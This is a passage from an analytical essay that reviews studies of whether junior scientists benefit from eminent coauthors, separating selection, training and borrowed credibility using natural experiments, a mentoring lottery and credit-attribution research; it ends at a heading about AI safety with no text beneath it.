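The selection explanation requires senior researchers to recognise promise that the record does not show, and the same study contains some evidence that this is difficult. Elite programmes have become more selective since the late 1980s, yet their graduates publish about as much as graduates did then. Each additional graduate is associated with about 1.4 to 1.6 more papers for the department, close to the average for all graduates, with no sign of a decline in larger cohorts. If departments could rank applicants accurately, the extra students they admitted in large years should have been the weakest.

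Both findings have other possible explanations. Leading journals have become harder to get into, so a better cohort might publish only as much as an earlier one did. Departments may also admit more people in years when the applicants are unusually good, which would hide any decline. Admissions committees know less about an applicant than an adviser knows about a student after two years, so the evidence counts more against selection at admission than against selection by advisers when they later choose which students to write papers with.

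Even so, Angrist and Diederichs could explain at most 14 percent of the variation in how much graduates published, using models that included the advisers' records and the students' early publications. They compare advisers to sports coaches, who also struggle to identify talent. A senior researcher could predict success much better than these models, but only with information that nobody has yet tested.

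### Rankings that last for decades

The selection explanation also requires that early differences between scientists last. The largest study of this, Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2025), followed 320,564 scientists in 16 disciplines and 38 mostly wealthy countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. It ranked them within their disciplines by papers per year, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals, and divided each ranking into tenths.

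Of the scientists in the top tenth in publishing years 5 to 14, 52 percent were also in the top tenth in years 15 to 24, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Only 162 of the 32,063 people in the bottom tenth, or 0.5 percent, moved to the top tenth. The pattern from mid-career to late career was similar. Being in the top tenth earlier was also by far the best predictor of being there later. In most disciplines it multiplied the odds by 12 to 23, after controls for gender, citations, team size and international collaboration.

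This pattern would appear if some people were simply better at research throughout their lives, but cumulative advantage would also produce it. In Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026), Kwiek describes how papers lead to grants, which lead to more papers. A scientist of average ability who received a large grant in year six could stay near the top for decades. Kwiek and Szymula say that either or both explanations could be true.

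The study's timing makes it even weaker evidence of fixed ability. Its first period begins in publishing year 5, after the three years in which Li and colleagues checked whether junior researchers had a top coauthor. If such a coauthor had helped a junior researcher get a good position or a first grant, that help would already have affected the researcher's rank. The lasting differences could therefore include the effects of early collaboration.

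Kwiek and Szymula give every author full credit for a joint paper, so someone who stays in a large, busy group will rank highly for as long as the group keeps publishing. In eight of the disciplines, working at one of the 200 institutions with the most publications raised the odds of reaching the late-career top tenth by 30 to 50 percent, which suggests that a scientist's surroundings matter too. Kwiek and Szymula also left out everyone who had quit science, and acknowledge that this gives their results a "success bias". Someone who published little for ten years and then left isn't counted as having failed to rise.

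The rankings also changed considerably. Nearly half of the scientists in the mid-career top tenth had not been there earlier, although most had been in the next two tenths down. Kwiek described this as "some mobility, not closure or total immobility." He also warned that publication figures are much less reliable for individuals than for large groups. A senior scientist who relied on them to choose a junior would often choose wrongly.

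### Winners without a famous coauthor

If talent matters more than early coauthors, many eminent scientists should have started their careers without an eminent coauthor. Krauss and colleagues found that most did. They took the 100 researchers with the highest h-index in each of eight fields, including genetics, cognitive psychology and network science. The average h-index in this group was 64, and a researcher with that score has 64 papers with at least 64 citations each. Only 27 percent of the researchers had written a paper with another of the top 100 in their field during their first five years of publishing. The share was highest in network science, at 42 percent.

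An early paper with a prominent researcher is not necessary for a distinguished career, but a sample of successful researchers can't show whether it helps, and neither could the counts of Nobel laureates. Suppose 10,000 people enter a field and 100 become prominent, 27 of whom had an early prominent coauthor. To know whether people with such a coauthor succeeded more often, we would also need to know how many of the other 9,900 had one.

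| Newcomers with an early prominent coauthor | Chance of prominence with one | Chance of prominence without one |
|---|---|---|
| 270 of 10,000 | 27 of 270 (10%) | 73 of 9,730 (0.75%) |
| 2,700 of 10,000 | 27 of 2,700 (1%) | 73 of 7,300 (1%) |

In the first case, people with a prominent coauthor are thirteen times as likely to win, and in the second they are no more likely to win than anyone else. The winners are the same in both cases, which differ only in how many of the 9,900 other people had such a coauthor. Krauss and colleagues did not collect data on those people.

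The benchmark they offer is that about 14 percent of junior researchers have written a paper with a senior one. But a senior researcher is much easier to find than one of the 100 most prominent people in a field, so the right figure for comparison is probably well below 14 percent. That would make the link between prominent coauthors and later success stronger than comparing 27 percent with 14 percent suggests.

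Krauss and colleagues identified the top 100 from data collected in 2021, so a coauthor they count as prominent might not have been prominent when the paper appeared. Two doctoral students who wrote a paper together in 1990 and both became famous would each count as having had a prominent early coauthor. Such a pair would be evidence that talented people find or help one another, but not that senior scientists help juniors.

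Within the group, early papers with other prominent researchers received more than twice as many citations as other early papers. Of the four early advantages, having these coauthors best predicted a researcher's later h-index. Krauss and colleagues conclude that collaborating with established researchers may be the best strategy for joining the scientific elite, but data on winners alone don't support that advice.

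### Juniors who gained nothing from a top coauthor

The best argument against the selection explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who found that a top coauthor made no difference to the juniors with the best early records. If top scientists only picked people who would succeed anyway, one might expect juniors with a top coauthor to do better in this group too. Li and colleagues suggest that the other juniors "may genuinely experience a shift in career trajectory" after working with a top scientist.

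Selection can explain this too. A top scientist's choice of coauthor is much more informative when the public record contains little evidence of a junior's ability than when it already shows that the junior is very good. Suppose the chances in the earlier example stay the same, but 95 percent of the juniors are strong instead of 20 percent. Then 54.1 percent of those with a top coauthor become top scientists, compared with 51.5 percent of those without one. The gap shrinks from 11 points to less than 3, even though collaboration has no effect in either case.

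A gap that small would also be hard to detect, because few researchers can have been in the top tenth on all three measures. If the measures were unrelated, only about 23 of the 22,601 researchers would have been. The measures are surely correlated, so the real number is higher, but an estimate from this group is bound to be much less certain than one from the thousands of juniors who were in the top tenth on none of them.

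The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' advice that juniors at less prestigious institutions have the most to gain. A top scientist who writes a paper with a student from a little-known university isn't relying on the university's name, and has probably seen something impressive in the student's work. That student may stand out more from others at the same university than a student who writes with a top scientist at Harvard. Among juniors at less prestigious institutions, those with a top coauthor would then do much better than those without one, even if the top scientist had only recognized their ability and not helped them.

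## Whether the same people would have succeeded anyway

Matched pairs can't rule out selection. A better test uses changes in a newcomer's access to a senior researcher that have nothing to do with the newcomer, such as when a professor retires, moves to another university or dies. Economists have studied the students and coauthors such professors left behind, as well as those of the many professors the German government expelled in 1933. In one mentoring programme, a lottery decided who got a place.

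### Physics students in Tokyo who changed advisers

*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) covers 1,484 physics students and their 119 advisers at the University of Tokyo. Students there join a professor's laboratory at the start of a two-year master's degree and usually stay for a doctorate. Selection is strong from the start because applicants name the professors they want, and the university admits only those accepted by one of these professors.

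When a professor leaves, the students rarely follow. Another member of the same lab or a professor in a closely related field takes them on. This happened to about 8 percent of the students, a little over a hundred people.

Kikuchi and Nakajima looked at how widely students' results varied after a change of adviser. Suppose some advisers add two papers to a student's doctoral record and others add none. A student who moves from a helpful adviser to an unhelpful one will end up two papers behind the first adviser's earlier students, and a student who moves the other way will end up two ahead. The average change may be zero, but the results of students who change advisers will vary more than those of students who stay. If talent alone decided how much students published, changing advisers would not affect the spread.

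To remove the effect of talent, they compared what each group of students published during the doctorate with what the same group published during the master's degree. They then subtracted the corresponding figure for an earlier group that had started with the same professor, and squared the result. Among groups that changed advisers, these squared differences were larger on average by an amount β, which depends on how much advisers differ:

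β = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the variance in advisers' ability to raise a student's output, and ρ is the correlation between the departing professor's ability and the replacement's. Nobody knows ρ, but a correlation can't be lower than −1, so σ² must be at least β/4. If ρ were zero, σ² would be β/2, and the typical difference between advisers would be about 40 percent larger than at that minimum.

Even on the cautious assumption, having an adviser one standard deviation better raised a student's doctoral output by 0.54 standard deviations. Similar studies of undergraduate teaching, which measure grades, find effects of about 0.05. The adviser effect was smaller but still positive when Kikuchi and Nakajima gave students no credit for papers written with their adviser, so it can't come only from the adviser's work or name on joint papers. It was larger when they left out retirements, which students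 might have expected when they chose a laboratory.

Their estimate that an adviser one standard deviation better adds 0.64 first-author papers in leading journals is hard to take literally. The average student published only 0.39, so an adviser one standard deviation below average would leave students with fewer than zero. A few exceptional advisers could account for the large estimate, but the method could also be overstating the differences between advisers.

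Losing an adviser could harm some students and free others to do better work, which would spread out their results even if all advisers were equally good. Kikuchi and Nakajima found that a change of adviser had no significant effect on average, but the average would also be close to zero if harm and benefit cancelled out. The students' results were only slightly more spread out than those of the same professors' previous students, but considerably more spread out than those of the students of similar professors who had stayed.

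The study is good evidence that advisers matter, but it doesn't show that famous advisers matter more. The best adviser in the data might be a little-known professor who reads drafts carefully. The study also follows students only until about four years after the doctorate.

### German mathematics after 1933

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines a larger shock with much longer consequences. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant. The 41 had received 47 percent of the citations to German mathematicians' papers from the preceding eight years.

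The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Ten departments improved on average because the people they lost had been less cited than those who stayed.

Waldinger collected data on the careers of all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen's students had always done better than most, so he compared changes over time, testing whether students did worse after 1933 at universities where the quality of the professors had fallen. He measured quality by the average citations to the professors' earlier work.

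| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 29.9% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for decades. They are hard to explain by selection, because students already working on a dissertation in 1933 had chosen their department without knowing what would happen to it. Selection is harder to rule out for students who finished later. German students changed university about once on average, so some of the best might have avoided Göttingen after 1933, which would also have lowered the department's results.

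The dismissals don't separate training from credibility as clearly. Most of the expelled professors soon emigrated, which made it extremely difficult to keep supervising their students. But the students also lost people who could have recommended them for jobs. Waldinger describes professors' letters about former students from this period as strikingly similar to modern academic references. A student who learned just as much from a less eminent replacement might still have had a worse chance of a professorship. The effect on dissertations is harder to explain by patronage, although a well-known professor's support could also have helped students publish in journals.

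If mathematicians in the 1930s already kept their names off their students' work, the students probably gained little credibility from joint papers. But Waldinger's estimates are for whole departments, so they may also reflect what students learned from other professors and from each other. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students whose careers suffered most had highly cited supervisors, which suggests that the individual supervisor mattered too.

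Established researchers seem to have depended less on their departments. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that a decline in department quality did not affect professors' own output, but the quality of their coauthors affected it strongly. He suggests that the department matters more to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere.

### When an eminent coauthor dies

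The closest test of coauthorship itself compares scientists whose eminent coauthors died suddenly with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors did not. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57, and followed 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools.

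After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent compared with that of the control group, with papers in frequently cited journals given more weight. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years, and the coauthors did not recover. Their output without the dead scientist also fell by about 5 percent, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole decline. The lasting effect is surprising because, on average, they had not published with that scientist for nine years.

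A lasting decline after the scientists' deaths is evidence against pure selection, and a gradual decline doesn't fit the immediate loss that borrowed credibility predicts. Azoulay and colleagues also looked for signs that the coauthors had depended on the dead scientists' influence. Losses were no greater for coauthors of scientists who had sat on government funding panels or collaborated with panel members. But the typical American medical grant lasts three to five years, so a loss of influence over funding might also take several years to show.

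Azoulay and colleagues think that when a scientist died, the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas. Output fell by more than 12 percent for coauthors whose work was closest in subject to the dead scientist's. It fell more when the scientist had been highly cited, but not when the scientist had been especially well funded. Coauthors who had only appeared in the middle of the same author lists as the dead scientist, and so may hardly have known them, had no net loss.

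However, most of these coauthors were already established. On average they had earned their last degree 24 years earlier and published 88 papers, compared with 140 for the eminent scientists. More than half had led a major government research grant. Only about 8 percent had trained under the scientist who died. Azoulay and colleagues excluded former trainees less than five years past their degree, and they describe the study as measuring the effects of one laboratory on another and "not mentorship".

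Its limited evidence on younger researchers is ambiguous. Losses were larger for coauthors earlier in their careers, and no longer statistically detectable for those more than 25 years past their degree. That fits both the training explanation, because younger people have more left to learn, and borrowed credibility, because they have less reputation of their own. Former trainees did not lose more than other coauthors, perhaps because they had already learned what their mentor had to teach. Their estimated decline was about 3 percent, compared with 8 percent for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

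### Researchers outside the circle

The first study covered only people who had written with the eminent scientist. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to everyone else in the same subfield. They used the deaths of 452 eminent scientists, some after long illnesses. With an algorithm that compares the subjects of medical papers, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields, each built around a paper that one of these scientists had led.

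After a subfield's leading scientist died, former coauthors' papers in that subfield fell by about 21 percent compared with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and within five years this increase had made up for the decline. Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to be very highly cited.

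Outsiders therefore seem to have stayed away while the eminent scientists were alive, although those scientists rarely had direct power to exclude them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that evaluate American medical grants, and another three edited journals. The increase came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a towering figure. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, says in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* that many other people in a field are invested in a star's ideas, so the star doesn't need to use any power personally.

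Top scientists can thus help the juniors who work with them and discourage researchers who don't, and both effects would widen the gap between the two groups. Discouragement probably isn't a large part of the gap, though, because the outsiders had moved from other subjects and did not write more papers overall after the death. They may have missed the chance to write some highly cited papers by staying away, but the newcomers to these subfields were "not necessarily novice scientists", so the effect on juniors in particular is unknown.

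### Coauthors with similar and different knowledge

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, tried to identify what coauthors lose when an eminent scientist dies. They used the unexpected deaths of 63 life scientists between 1995 and 2008 and 9,263 pairs of a deceased scientist and a coauthor.

They measured how much the two people's knowledge differed by comparing the journals each had published in. Two journals are close if they cite the same other journals in similar proportions. The distance between two researchers is the average distance between the journals of one's papers and the journals of the other's. Suppose the dead scientist published only in one journal, and the coauthor published half of their papers there and half in a journal at distance 0.6 from it. The distance between the researchers is then the average of 0 and 0.6, or 0.3.

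After a scientist died, the quality of their coauthors' work fell significantly only if the coauthors' knowledge had been close to the scientist's. The number of papers fell more for the closest and most distant coauthors than for those in between.

Si and Wang explain this with a simple model in which a coauthor at distance d loses two things:

loss = a(1 − d)² + b·d²

The first term stands for shared expertise, such as unwritten know-how and ideas that only a specialist could use, and it matters most when d is near 0. The second stands for skills the coauthor lacks and can't easily replace, and it matters most when d is near 1. (Their model allows other exponents above 1.) If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the loss is 0.6 for the closest coauthors, 0.25 for those at d = 0.5 and 0.4 for the most distant. If high-quality work depends almost entirely on shared expertise, b is close to 0 when the loss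 is measured in quality, and only the closest coauthors lose much.

They say their results are consistent with this model but do not prove it. The results do count against another common idea, that partners are most valuable to each other at a moderate distance, because people at that distance should have lost the most.

Junior researchers usually start in their supervisor's specialty, so they are probably among the coauthors closest to the supervisor in specialty. If Si and Wang's results apply to them, losing an eminent supervisor would reduce the quality of their work by more than the loss of joint papers would explain. That would fit the idea that senior researchers pass on knowledge. It is hard to explain by the benefit of a well-known name, which should help specialists and non-specialists alike. But Si and Wang did not study juniors separately, and a senior specialist who loses a partner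 in the same field may not have been learning from that partner.

### A lottery for mentoring

Only one of these designs deliberately used chance. The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women runs CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female economists early in a faculty job. From 2004 the organisers assigned places by lottery among applicants, to compare women who attended with those who applied but did not get a place. Participants met in small groups with senior women in their field, discussed one another's research and got advice on topics such as publishing, grants and tenure.

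Francine Blau, Janet Currie, Rachel Croson and Donna Ginther, who ran the trial, reported in 2010 that after five years the women who had attended the first workshop averaged three more publications than those who had lost the lottery, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have a paper in a top journal. These figures cover only one year's participants. In a 2020 follow-up with more participants, they found that women who had attended were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at a highly ranked institution.

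Because a lottery decided who took part, selection can't explain the difference. Borrowed credibility in its usual form can't either, since the programme did not involve writing papers with the mentors. The participants may have gained contacts as well as advice, and a mentor who knew someone's work could later recommend her. Still, the workshop lasted only a few days, far less than an apprenticeship, so the result suggests that senior people can pass on some of what they offer quickly.

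CeMENT's participants already had doctorates and faculty jobs, so the trial can't show what happens to a student who writes a first paper with a famous scientist. A programme for women in economics may also be especially useful because women are a minority in the field and have fewer informal sources of advice.

### The experiment nobody has run

Together, these studies make it very unlikely that selection explains the whole advantage. When senior people left or died, or when a lottery offered access to them, other researchers' results changed even though their talent had not. The comparisons of economics departments over time were too imprecise to show this.

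The evidence also suggests that established researchers help by more than putting their names on papers. When a scientist died, their coauthors' output fell even on papers that would never have carried the scientist's name. Students in Tokyo benefited from good advisers even on papers the advisers did not coauthor, and CeMENT's mentors did not coauthor their mentees' papers. But recommendations and introductions can help someone without appearing on an author list, and none of the studies rules out that explanation.

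It's much harder to say how much of the advantage Li and colleagues found would remain in a fair test, because no study has all the features such a test requires.

| Study | Who was affected | Senior person | Joint papers | What changed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and Nakajima | Graduate students | Any adviser, famous or not | Some | Retirements, moves and deaths |
| Waldinger | Doctoral students | A whole department | Not measured | Dismissals |
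| Azoulay and colleagues | Mostly established researchers | Eminent | Yes | Sudden deaths |
| Si and Wang | Coauthors in general | Eminent | Yes | Unexpected deaths |
| CeMENT trial | Early-career faculty | Senior, not necessarily eminent | No | Lottery |

The studies of newcomers don't isolate the effect of famous coauthors, which has mostly been studied in more experienced researchers. Nearly all of these studies also measure the effect of losing a senior researcher, which may not be the reverse of gaining one. A student whose adviser leaves halfway through a project loses time as well as a teacher, while someone who gains a famous coauthor may only be replacing a good but less famous one.

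No experiment has randomly assigned junior researchers to write a first paper with either a top scientist or a competent researcher who isn't famous. Ma and colleagues worried that random assignment could harm students, but a top scientist with more good applicants than places could draw lots among them, as CeMENT did. Comparing people who narrowly won fellowships with those who narrowly missed them, as some have proposed, would avoid random assignment altogether.

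The size of the experiment would be a bigger problem. Researchers would need about 200 juniors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the raw gap Li and colleagues found, between 15.7 and 27.2 percent. If a top coauthor really raised the rate from 15.7 to only about 20 percent, as the regressions suggest, they would need more than 1,200 in each group, and they would have to wait twenty years for the answer.

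## Whether the advantage lasts once the newcomer works alone

A fair experiment would take twenty years, but newcomers' later work already offers some evidence of what they keep from working with an eminent coauthor. It also shows what they may have lost, such as some of the credit for their own work or time to pursue their own subject.

### Who gets the credit for a joint paper

Merton saw that a famous coauthor could help a paper and still hurt its junior author, because readers remember the name they already know and tend to attribute joint work to that person, whoever did most of it. He thought the loss was often temporary, since readers give the junior author more credit for the joint paper once he or she has done important independent work. Junior authors who leave research don't get this later credit.

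Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, tried to measure the loss by comparing each author's work with the credit they received. They estimated the work from macros, which are shorthand commands, in the LaTeX source files of 1.6 million papers. If a paper contains a macro that one of its authors had used before, the method treats this as a sign that the person helped write it. In one two-author paper from 2011, 8 macros matched one author's other files and 40 matched the other's, so the estimated shares were one-sixth and five-sixths. They checked the method against 469 statements in which authors had described their own contributions. Of the writing contributions the method identified, 87 percent were correct, and it found 71 percent of those that authors had reported.

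They estimated credit with an algorithm based on which papers other researchers cite together. Suppose ten later papers cite a joint paper by a student and a professor, and six of the ten also cite an older paper that the professor wrote with someone else. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the joint paper has a weight of ten and gives each author 5 points. The older paper has a weight of six and gives the professor another 3. The professor then has 8 of the pair's 13 points, so he or she gets 62 percent of the credit for the joint paper and the student gets 38 percent.

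In two-author papers, the first author did almost the same amount of writing as the last author but received 8 percent less credit. In six-author papers, the first author did 42 percent more of the writing but received 13 percent less credit. Career length predicted who got the most credit better than having done most of the writing did.

Part of this result comes from the algorithm itself, which gives more credit to anyone with other well-known papers on the subject, and those people are usually older. The algorithm does seem to capture something real, since it identified the laureates on 81 percent of Nobel-winning papers with several authors, but nobody observed readers assigning credit. The method for estimating work probably misses some of what newcomers do, because a student with no earlier papers has no macros on record. The true gap between newcomers' work and their credit may therefore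 be larger.

The algorithm also allows for the reassessment Merton described. The student's share of the credit rises if they later write well-known papers on the same subject that people cite alongside the joint paper. Yang and colleagues therefore advise junior scientists to build a coherent body of work instead of working on many topics.

The credit that coauthors receive for a joint paper may add up to more than 100 percent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, one study of economists estimated that those with surnames from A to M received 82 percent of the credit for their joint papers, while those with surnames from N to Z received 68 percent. An even split between two authors would give each 50 percent. A newcomer could therefore get less credit than a senior coauthor for a joint paper and still gain more from it than from a less noticed paper of their own.

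### Larger teams and weaker signals

Newcomers may lose out by coauthoring even if readers have no bias towards famous names. When a paper has many authors, universities and funders learn less from it about each one. This matters little for established researchers, who have long records, but a newcomer may have no other work to show.

Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, tested this idea with a survey that has followed people with doctorates from American universities since 1973. The survey also tracks people who stop publishing, so the study is not limited to those who kept publishing. They compared people by the average number of authors per paper in their field around the time they graduated. This average rose from 1.8 in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004.

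The researchers did not use the size of each person's own teams, and they explain why by analogy to an exam graded on a curve. Students who study more do better than their classmates, but if everyone studies more, the average grade stays the same. Similarly, joining a larger team may help one newcomer get ahead of others even if the growth of teams hurts newcomers as a group.

For each additional author per paper in their field, graduates were 25 percent less likely to get a tenure-track job, 28 percent less likely to get tenure and 11 percent less likely to win federal research funding. Women were slightly more likely to leave academia, but men were not, which suggests that many men stayed in temporary jobs.

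These estimates may be too large. If each additional author lowers the rate of getting a tenure-track job by 25 percent, the increase of 1.8 authors would lower it by about 40 percent (1 − 0.75^1.8). The share of academics in tenure-track or tenured jobs ten to twelve years after the doctorate fell by only about a third, from 39.6 to 27.1 percent. Andalón and colleagues conclude that team size more than explains the decline, but an effect larger than the whole decline could also mean that the estimates include the effect of something else, such as the number of people competing for each job. When the US National Institutes of Health doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, teams in basic biomedical fields grew by about half an author more than teams in other sciences. The money probably paid for more students and postdoctoral researchers, who made the teams larger and later competed for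 professorships.

The study did not record whether anyone's coauthors were eminent, but it still matters for newcomers who join a famous laboratory, because such laboratories are often large. Andalón and colleagues point out that the head of a very large laboratory knows less about each member, so their recommendations are less informative. The biologist William Martin told Research Professional News that a small group lets young scientists become visible without being overshadowed by others doing the same thing. He also thought that outstanding young scientists would do well in small or large groups.

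### How far to move from a mentor

Newcomers can make their own contribution easier to see by working on something their mentor doesn't. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined how far newcomers should move from their mentor's topics, studying more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics.

For each mentor and mentee, they built a network of all the papers either person had written, linking two papers whenever a later paper cited both. An algorithm then divided the network into clusters, which they treated as topics. Some topics were central to the mentor's work, some were minor parts of it, and some were new, meaning only the mentee had published on them.

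They also measured the distance between the two people's work as the average number of links between a mentee's paper and a mentor's paper:

L = (sum of the distances between every mentee paper and every mentor paper) / (number of mentee papers × number of mentor papers)

If each person has written two papers, there are four distances to average. If these are 1, 1, 2 and 4, then L is 8 / 4, or 2.

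Xing and colleagues found that mentees whose research topics were moderately distant from their mentors' had more citations over their careers than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. The pattern held in all three fields, and also when they measured distance from the wording of titles and abstracts. The most cited fifth of mentees were more likely than others to combine their mentor's topics with new ones. Those in this group who overtook their mentors had tended to start in the mentor's secondary topics and then develop subjects of their own.

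In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with their mentor after the first five years had fewer citations in the long run. In physics, this was true of those who wrote more papers with their mentor during the first five years. In all three fields, however, mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more citations.

The analysis of distance covers only people with long careers, and the calculations on collaborators require careers of at least thirty years. As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out mentees who tried to become independent early and failed. Moving a moderate distance might be the best choice for people whose careers last but a risky one for someone who has just graduated.

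Findings differ for the years just after training. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in 5,632 American laboratories between 1985 and 2009 and then ran their own. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's were more likely to win a major government grant in their first ten years of independence. They also published more papers and received more citations, and their work was no less disruptive.

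The two findings can both be right, because they cover different stages of a career. A new laboratory head needs a grant soon, and reviewers will want evidence that the applicant can do the work, which is easier to provide on a familiar subject. Citations and prizes build up over a whole career, so a new subject has more time to produce results, which would fit the success of Ma and colleagues' protégés who changed topic. But the early advantage may partly reflect selection. Some advisers don't usually let departing trainees take projects with them, though they may make exceptions for the ones they think are best.

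In an earlier version of the overlap study, Ding and colleagues tested whether staying close to an adviser's subject helps scientists by lending them the adviser's credibility. They compared scientists who had trained with the same adviser, and also looked at what changed when an adviser won a major scientific award. The benefit of staying close shrank as the adviser became better known, whereas it should have grown if it came mainly from the adviser's name. This is good evidence that close overlap helps for another reason, and Ding and colleagues think it helps scientists pick up more of the adviser's unwritten knowledge. However, a famous adviser might also draw credit away from former students who work on the same subject, which could hide any benefit from the name.

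### From one group to a wider network

Newcomers also have to decide whom to work with after they leave the senior person's group. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) followed the coauthors of 35,708 physicists from year 5 to year 15 of their careers. It counted each physicist's coauthors and measured the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible pairs of those coauthors who had written together. A physicist with four coauthors has six possible pairs, so if three of the pairs have written together, the coefficient is 3 / 6, or 0.5. A student who has only written papers with one close-knit laboratory might score 1.

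She and colleagues adjusted both measures for the number of papers each person had written, and sorted the physicists into ten patterns of change. The most successful group started with loosely connected coauthors, then gained new ones quickly while the network became more tightly connected. This group had the most papers, the most citations per paper, and the highest chance of becoming principal investigators, whom the study defines as people with at least three papers as last author.

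Physicists who began in a tight circle, as many students of one senior researcher do, had better results if they moved quickly to a moderately connected network. It is less clear whether they should also have added many new coauthors. Among those whose networks loosened, those whose networks grew faster than expected had more citations per paper, but those whose networks grew more slowly were more likely to become principal investigators.

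These patterns fit the idea that newcomers benefit from leaving a mentor's circle and building their own, but they are weak evidence for it. The study excluded anyone whose career lasted less than fifteen years or who became a principal investigator within five. The sorting procedure also split a group only if the two halves differed in success, so some differences between the final groups were inevitable. A talented physicist will also attract new collaborators, so the growing network could be a result of success.

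### When a coauthor becomes more prominent

Relying on a senior coauthor can also hurt a scientist's performance while the collaboration continues. In *The Downside of Co-Author Success in Scientific Collaborations*, Andersen, Mors and Jeppesen (2025) studied 1,553 scientists and 4,433 of their papers. When a scientist's coauthors became more prominent in the network of collaborators, the scientist's own performance fell. Andersen and colleagues think the coauthors took on more projects and had less time for the joint one.

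An earlier version of the study, in Jeppesen (2021), *Essays on Knowledge Networks, Scientific Impact and New Knowledge Adoption*, covered scientists who had used the neutron research facilities at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It measured a coauthor's prominence by how many collaborators they had and how well connected those collaborators were, and a scientist's performance by citations, adjusted for the journal. The loss was greater when the coauthors' own performance was also improving, presumably because ambitious papers take more time. One senior scientist with about twelve people working for him said his most important task was to "ensure that I don't become a bottleneck on the papers."

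The loss became a gain when everyone on the team worked in the same specialty, perhaps because the others could do the busy coauthor's share. Most newcomers start in their supervisor's specialty, so they may be less exposed to this problem than the average scientist in the study. Si and Wang found that the closest specialists had the largest fall in quality when an eminent coauthor died, but a busy coauthor can still answer questions.

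The result concerns coauthors who are becoming prominent, not those who already are. Jeppesen notes that scientists generally perform better when their coauthors are already central in the network. A very successful joint paper could also raise all its coauthors' standing in one year and make their next papers look disappointing by comparison. The study controls for each scientist's earlier performance, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

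### Papers without a top scientist

Lost credit and a busy coauthor are real drawbacks, but they don't seem to cancel the advantage in Li and colleagues' study. Among juniors who were not in the top tenth on any measure, those with an early top coauthor received more citations per paper, even on work without a top scientist. If the only benefit were the senior coauthor's name, and it helped only the papers it appeared on, this lead should not exist.

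Three limitations make the finding less decisive. A paper without a top scientist may still include other members of that scientist's laboratory, so it isn't necessarily independent work. Readers may also know the researcher from the earlier joint papers, so the researcher could still benefit from the top scientist's reputation. The study includes only people who published for twenty years, so its average is higher than it would be if it counted those who lost so much credit that they failed to get a job.

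In contrast, Kelty and colleagues found that early collaborators of a much smaller elite in physics lost much of their lead when the joint papers were excluded. Both studies could be right if the most famous scientists add the most to the papers they sign, because their coauthors would then lose more when those papers are excluded.

Li and colleagues' finding of a lasting lead counts against the simplest version of the borrowed-credibility explanation, but it can't show whether the newcomers learned anything. Selection would also produce a lasting lead, since gifted people should write good papers with anyone.

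### What to look for in later work

Some patterns would be more informative than the average number of citations on later papers.

| Evidence from the newcomer's other work | Borrowed credibility | Training | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written before meeting the senior person | No better than those of similar peers | No better than those of similar peers | Already better |
| Papers in a field where few people know the senior person | Advantage disappears | General skill still helps, but specialised knowledge doesn't | Advantage remains |
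| New papers after the senior person wins a major prize, if the two no longer work together | More attention than before | No change | No change |
| Timing of the advantage | Largest while the name is fresh | Grows as the newcomer uses what they learned | Present from the start |

The students in Ma and colleagues' study started slowly and later pulled ahead, which looks most like an effect of training, but selection could also explain it. Papers written before the collaboration would be better evidence of selection, but few newcomers have any. Researchers could instead look at papers that newcomers wrote with other people in the year of their first paper with the senior person, when they would have had little time to learn from that person.

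Researchers who make a large change of subject usually lose citations, whether or not they once worked with a top scientist. A test of whether the advantage lasts in a new field would therefore have to compare former coauthors of top scientists with peers who had moved equally far. If the former coauthors still did better among readers who had never heard of the senior scientist, borrowed credibility could not easily explain the difference.

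## What a senior name conveys in AI safety

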